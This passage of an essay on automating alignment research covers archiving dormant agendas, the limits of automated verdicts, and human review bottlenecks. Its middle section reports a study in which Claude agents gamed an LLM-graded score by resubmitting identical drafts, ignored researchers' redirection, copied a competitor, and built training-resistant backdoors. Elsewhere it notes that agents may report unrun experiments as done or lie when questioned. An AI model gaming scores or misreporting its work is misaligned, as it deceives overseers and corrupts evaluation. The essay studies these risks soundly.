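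Alignment researchers also publish an unusual amount of informal work. Blog posts and comments on LessWrong often record doubts and disagreements that a journal article would leave out. For example, Barnes and Irving discussed how to run debate experiments in a comment thread that is still available. An agent can read far more of this than any person could, so the field may have lost less than the laser builders' experience suggests. But an agent can find only what someone wrote down, and people who drop an idea because they lost interest rarely write a post about it.

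Agents could also leave a better record than people have. The logbooks from Hugging Face's ICML exercise included failures, and if companies publish such logs, future researchers will know much more about what has already failed. But the logs won't cover research done before agents began keeping them, and they can be misleading if an agent reports its plan as complete when some of the experiments never ran.

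### What to save now

Better agents will make it easier to repair old software and rebuild methods from good descriptions, but they won't recover records that no longer exist. How long the field can safely wait therefore depends on what is at risk of being lost.

| What may disappear | What a better agent could do later | What it couldn't recover | What to do now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working code | Repair it or rebuild it from the paper | Important details that nobody noticed | Archive the code with its library versions and sample outputs |
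| Data and open weights | Find similar data or train another model | The original human judgements and the exact model | Keep copies in more than one place |
| Commercial models | Test the idea on a different model | An exact comparison with the old results | Ask companies to keep the weights and let researchers use them |
| Private documents | Guess what the team tried and repeat it | What the team found and believed | Get permission to publish before the team breaks up |
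| Unpublished failures | Run the experiments again | How many people tried, and how hard | Publish short reports of failures |
| Reasons for stopping | Suggest plausible reasons | The actual reasons | Interview the researchers who left |

Most of these steps take little effort, and in the cost model, basic records seemed worth keeping even when full upkeep did not. Recording what researchers remember is the most urgent step, because someone who can explain an experiment today may have forgotten it in three years. Code on GitHub can probably wait a little longer, but archiving it takes so little effort that there is no good reason to delay.

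An interview alone may miss the details that matter most, because experts don't always know what they are. The laser builders would not have mentioned the length of a wire if they thought it was unimportant. To find such details, an agent could try to rebuild the experiment now, while the original researchers can still answer questions. Each error would show them something they forgot to write down. At RECLAIM's prices, the attempt would cost about $12 and take a few hours of the researchers' time, and it would be useful even if the agent failed.

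## How much human judgement does an automated verdict still need?

An agent's verdict on a dormant idea can be useful but still a poor guide to whether the idea works. This is illustrated by the earlier assumptions that 5% of dormant ideas work and that an automated test detects 40% of those and wrongly passes 10% of the others.

Of 1,000 such ideas, 115 pass, and 20 of those work. A pass therefore raises an idea's chance of working from 5% to about 17%. Of the 885 ideas that fail, 30 work, so a fail lowers the chance only to about 3.4%.

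| Test | Chance after a pass | Chance after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detects 40%, wrongly passes 10% | 17% | 3.4% |
| Detects 80%, wrongly passes 10% | 30% | 1.2% |
| Detects 40%, wrongly passes 1% | 68% | 3.1% |

Cutting the number of false passes makes a pass much more convincing but hardly changes how convincing a fail is. To trust a fail, we need a test that misses fewer working ideas.

Whether a person should check the verdict depends on how much the idea would be worth if it worked. In the cost model, a human test costs $150,000 and recognises 80% of working ideas. If an idea has a 5% chance of working, the test pays for itself when a working idea would be worth at least $3.75 million. That threshold drops to about $1.1 million after an agent's pass and rises to about $5.5 million after a fail. The agent's verdict therefore changes the decision only for ideas worth between those two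 amounts. Below that range a human test isn't worth paying for even after a pass, and above it the test is worth paying for even after a fail.

### Repeated runs can share their mistakes

Running the test again helps most when the runs' errors are independent. Three fails would then lower the chance that an idea works from 5% to about 1.5%. If every run had the same errors, three fails would lower it only to 3.4%, the same as one fail. Real runs probably fall in between. For example, if there is a 50% chance that the second and third runs simply repeat the first one's result, three fails lower the chance that the idea works to about 2.6%.

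Arcadia Impact, an organisation with an alignment research team, has studied what happens when agents repeat a whole project. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026) describes three of the team's projects. In each, a small group of Claude agents submitted findings to a scoring system, which ranked them on a leaderboard. The agents could read one another's work. A typical run lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions.

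In one project, the agents had to install a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, and make it survive further training. They reached the top score almost immediately, so they invented harder tests and used those to improve their methods. They eventually produced a result that the team considered correct and useful. When the team repeated the project with one fewer agent, the new group also decided that the top score was too easy to reach, built harder tests and tried equivalent strategies.

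Another project went badly both times. The agents had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions, and language models graded the drafts. The agents soon noticed that the same text could score 5.75 or 3.0, so they kept resubmitting it, hoping for a lucky score. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The researchers asked them to try new things and adjusted the scoring weights, but the agents went back to resubmitting.

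For the rerun, the team replaced Claude Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.8, changed the number of agents and allowed 16 hours instead of 6. These agents also resubmitted identical drafts. Both groups chose the same main evidence, the percentage of an AI evaluation framework's changes that Claude had written, although nobody had suggested it.

Two reruns are too few to show how often agents reach the same wrong verdict about an idea. Still, switching models, an obvious way to get more independent results, made little difference here. Both models came from Anthropic, so a model from another company might have behaved more differently. The team also acknowledges that telling the agents which conclusion to argue for may have encouraged them to game the score.

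Resubmission makes a pass less informative too. Suppose an agent can take the illustrative test ten times, with independent results, and report a pass if it passes once. Nearly every working idea will pass, but so will 65% of the ideas that don't work. A reported pass then raises the chance that the idea works from 5% to only about 7%. Readers of the agent's report need to know how many attempts came before the success.

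A human reader may not notice the problem. In Arcadia's remaining project, agents had to teach a model some invented concepts, and the researcher in charge thought they had all stayed focused. The team then paused agents partway through the run, copied their conversations and asked the copies about their goals. One agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, and another had submitted at least ten near-identical entries to take advantage of random variation in the score.

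The researcher on the blog post project made the opposite mistake and dismissed the whole rerun, although it contained some useful work. After restarting without its earlier conversation, one agent began gathering and analysing data from the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, but it went back to trying to raise its score when it lost first place. The team suspects that researchers who already have an impression of a run ask an AI system to search the logs for what they expect to find. Asking the agents directly helped, but agents can lie, and asking whether they would behave differently without a competition may prompt the answer.

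To make results easier to judge, one forum reader suggested that the research agent submit only instructions, and that a separate agent build the method from them before anything received a score. Instructions clear enough for the second agent should also be clear enough for a person. The same reader had tried to prevent score-chasing by telling Claude that a hidden test set was what really mattered, but Claude's last 13 submissions still varied little except in their random numbers.

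### What a reviewer can check

Many research agents leave too little evidence for someone else to check their verdicts. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate some or all of the research process. Of these, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution logs that a reviewer would need to reproduce a run. The same share reported a method for checking whether their results were new.

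Nine of the systems could use the results of one experiment to choose the next without human help. In seven of them, the only check on each result was a mechanical rerun. The developers of another claimed a stronger check, but nobody outside had confirmed it. Only a materials-science system that predates language-model agents had external validation. The sample is small, and the people classifying the systems agreed less about autonomy and novelty checks than about what each system had released. Even so, RECLAIM's agents claimed far more reproductions than its auditor confirmed, so a missing log is a serious gap.

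Logs help a reviewer check one result, but someone also has to combine many results into a judgement about the idea. Bowkis and colleagues think people are unreliable at this too, because the results share assumptions and methods. Agents add to the problem because many of them share weights and training data. If a reviewer treats fifty related experiments as independent, the overall conclusion can be badly wrong even when every experiment is sound.

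They also expect agents' errors to be harder to spot than human ones. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. For example, an agent testing whether a model schemes might name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model.

### Who can recognise a working idea?

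A reviewer who has never worked on an agenda may not know what to look for, however good the logs are. Companies have a similar difficulty with outside research. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argue that a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially depends largely on what the firm already knows. They cite a study in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did.

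A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in, an effect Cohen and Levinthal called lockout. The firm stops noticing developments that should change its opinion of the field. Its knowledge also becomes more expensive to rebuild, so returning may be a poor investment even after the firm realises what it has missed. Hiring experts only partly solves this, because they need time to learn how the firm works and what it needs.

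Alignment researchers could similarly lose the knowledge they need to judge work on a dormant agenda. Suppose an agent reports that a new debate protocol works, but nobody involved remembers the obfuscated arguments problem. The reviewers may not ask whether the test included such arguments, and they could approve a protocol that fails on the cases that first made people doubt debate.

The danger of relying on an automated verdict alone depends on how hard the result is to understand. According to Cohen and Levinthal, a firm's own research contributes most to absorptive capacity when outside knowledge is difficult to learn, and contributes nothing when anyone can use that knowledge without special expertise. A method that raises an automatic score across many models may therefore need little specialist judgement, while a new argument about what it means for a model to know something would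 need much more.

Keeping one specialist may not be enough either. Cohen and Levinthal described gatekeepers, people who follow outside developments and explain them to their group. A gatekeeper is of limited use if the group doesn't know enough to follow the explanation. The only specialist in an alignment agenda might correctly recognise that it has started to work but still fail to persuade anyone.

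The comparison has limits. Cohen and Levinthal were writing about companies, and they tested their theory indirectly, by asking whether research spending responds to how much there is to learn and how hard it is to learn. Alignment researchers can often get advice from people at other organisations, while a company may not be able to get it from competitors. Agents could also make it easier to return to an old agenda by teaching newcomers its history. The field can retain some knowledge without dedicated upkeep. Bowman and Irving, for instance, could return to debate because they had stayed in alignment research.

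### When review becomes the bottleneck

Even if enough people understand the old agendas, agents may produce results faster than those people can read them. Software companies have already run into this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The company counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they are added to the product.

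The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was writing roughly twice as many pull requests as in early 2025. The company's total had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing had grown only 1.5-fold.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
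| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company kept up mainly by moving review to AI systems, and more of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. Quality didn't obviously suffer, since the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed roughly flat and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. But these measures can miss slow-growing problems, such as code that nobody understands well enough to maintain. He and colleagues studied only one company, which had generous AI budgets and many new projects, so they regard its productivity gain as an upper bound.

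*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a debate between programmers who see human review as the obstacle to faster development and those who want a human to remain accountable at every step. It gives the example of StrongDM, a company whose instructions to its agents forbid humans to review code.

Producing more code also doesn't guarantee a similar increase in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted successive generations of AI tools. Together, the tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of releases by 30%. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately, but total use of new apps didn't increase. Either many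 of the extra apps were poor or users hadn't found them yet, and the data can't distinguish between the two.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to stages that still need people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This measures how easily one can replace the other, and zero would mean that they are useful only in fixed proportions. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows the effect. If X is the agents' output and H is human effort, both starting at 1, the final output is

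(½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling X while H stays the same raises final output by 21%, and making X unlimited raises it by only 26%. If the number of revived ideas depended on automated tests (X) and human judgement (H) in this way, even unlimited free testing would increase it by only about a quarter.

Nobody has estimated this figure for research, and Demirer and colleagues warn that their numbers may not apply outside software. Human review could be less of a bottleneck for revisiting old ideas, because a company has to decide what to do with every code change but a funder can leave most failed tests unread. In the illustrative batch of 1,000 ideas, only 115 pass, so one person could spend a day on each and finish in about half a year. A day would be enough to catch obvious mistakes, but not to replace a full human test. Reading the 885 failures with the same care would take about three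 and a half years, so most of the 30 working ideas among them would probably stay lost.

Alignment research is likely to be harder to review than software in some respects. When a careless review misses errors in software, crashes and customer complaints reveal some of them later. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* pointed out that progress in AI capabilities also has fairly objective measures, such as revenue, while alignment depends on human judgement that may be wrong. If reviewers wrongly approve an oversight method, the first clear sign of their mistake could be a serious failure in a deployed system.

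Some evidence comes from software closer to AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* analysed pull requests in the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. Human reviewers usually looked at a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of human-written ones, and the median gap was 8.1 percentage points. But at their company, He and colleagues found no such gap once they allowed for the author, the month and the size of the change. Using agents therefore doesn't inevitably lead to less review, but these are studies of code, and nobody has measured how carefully people read agents' research conclusions.

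### Directing agents or evaluating them

If human attention is the scarce resource, it matters where alignment researchers spend it. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) argued that they should keep developing long-term agendas even if capable AI is only a few years away. A future AI system doing research could use even a hopelessly incomplete agenda to decide what to work on. Without one, people would have to rely more on the system's own judgement about which problems matter.

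One commenter on Nesov's post disagreed, estimating that short timelines probably reduce the usefulness of such research by a factor of ten. The commenter argued that a half-finished paper is better than nothing, but that researchers could spend the same hours on the safety of existing systems or on AI policy. Another reader argued that incomplete notes would give an AI system ideas to elaborate, but would not provide a safer alternative that is almost ready to use and already has supporters.

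Nesov's argument is strongest for agendas that nobody has stated clearly. If a dormant agenda has a good written account of its goal, open problems and failed approaches, an agent can use that account even if nobody still works on the agenda. More human work then adds direction only if it improves the account. However, agents that started from researchers' ideas on jailbreaks soon converged on the popular methods anyway, so written direction may have little effect on its own. Arcadia's agents likewise kept following their original instruction to maximise a score when researchers later asked for something else. An agenda therefore has to shape the agent's task and score from the start.

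A different view is that people should hand agents the experiments they can run, and move to designing evaluations and working on vaguer problems. One forum contributor advises researchers not to start large engineering projects unless they have a clear reason to do them now. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* suggests a workflow in which Claude finds promising methods and people refine them. Bowkis and colleagues expect that in the early stages of automation, people will still make the hardest judgements, including whether a result will hold outside the experiment, whether agents have gamed a metric, and whether the evidence as a whole is good enough.

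Improving evaluation has an advantage over maintaining individual agendas because one good test can serve many ideas. In the illustrative example, cutting the false-pass rate from 10% to 1% raised the chance that a passing idea works from 17% to 68%. Someone maintaining a single agenda who judged it equally well would improve the verdict only on that agenda.

Designing a fair test of an agenda requires knowing it well. A newcomer testing Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) might never think to add a character's opinion to the prompt, and a probe that had learned to predict someone's opinion could then pass as a truth detector. People who have seen the method fail are often best placed to write such a test. Someone who maintains the agenda could put that knowledge into an evaluation and then leave, though the test would cover only the failures they thought of.

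Agents may eventually take over some evaluation design too. In Arcadia's backdoor project, the agents found that the official metric was too easy and built harder ones, though the researchers still had to verify the result. The team plans to measure whether projects go better when people spend longer defining the task and metric, which would show how much this work contributes.

Moving all alignment researchers to evaluation could also weaken the judgement that evaluation depends on. Cohen and Levinthal cite evidence that firms that do their own research are better at using research done elsewhere. If alignment researchers likewise gain much of their judgement from doing research, those who stop running experiments may gradually become worse at spotting flaws in an agent's experiments. Some of them would then have to keep doing hands-on research, even where an agent could do it more cheaply.
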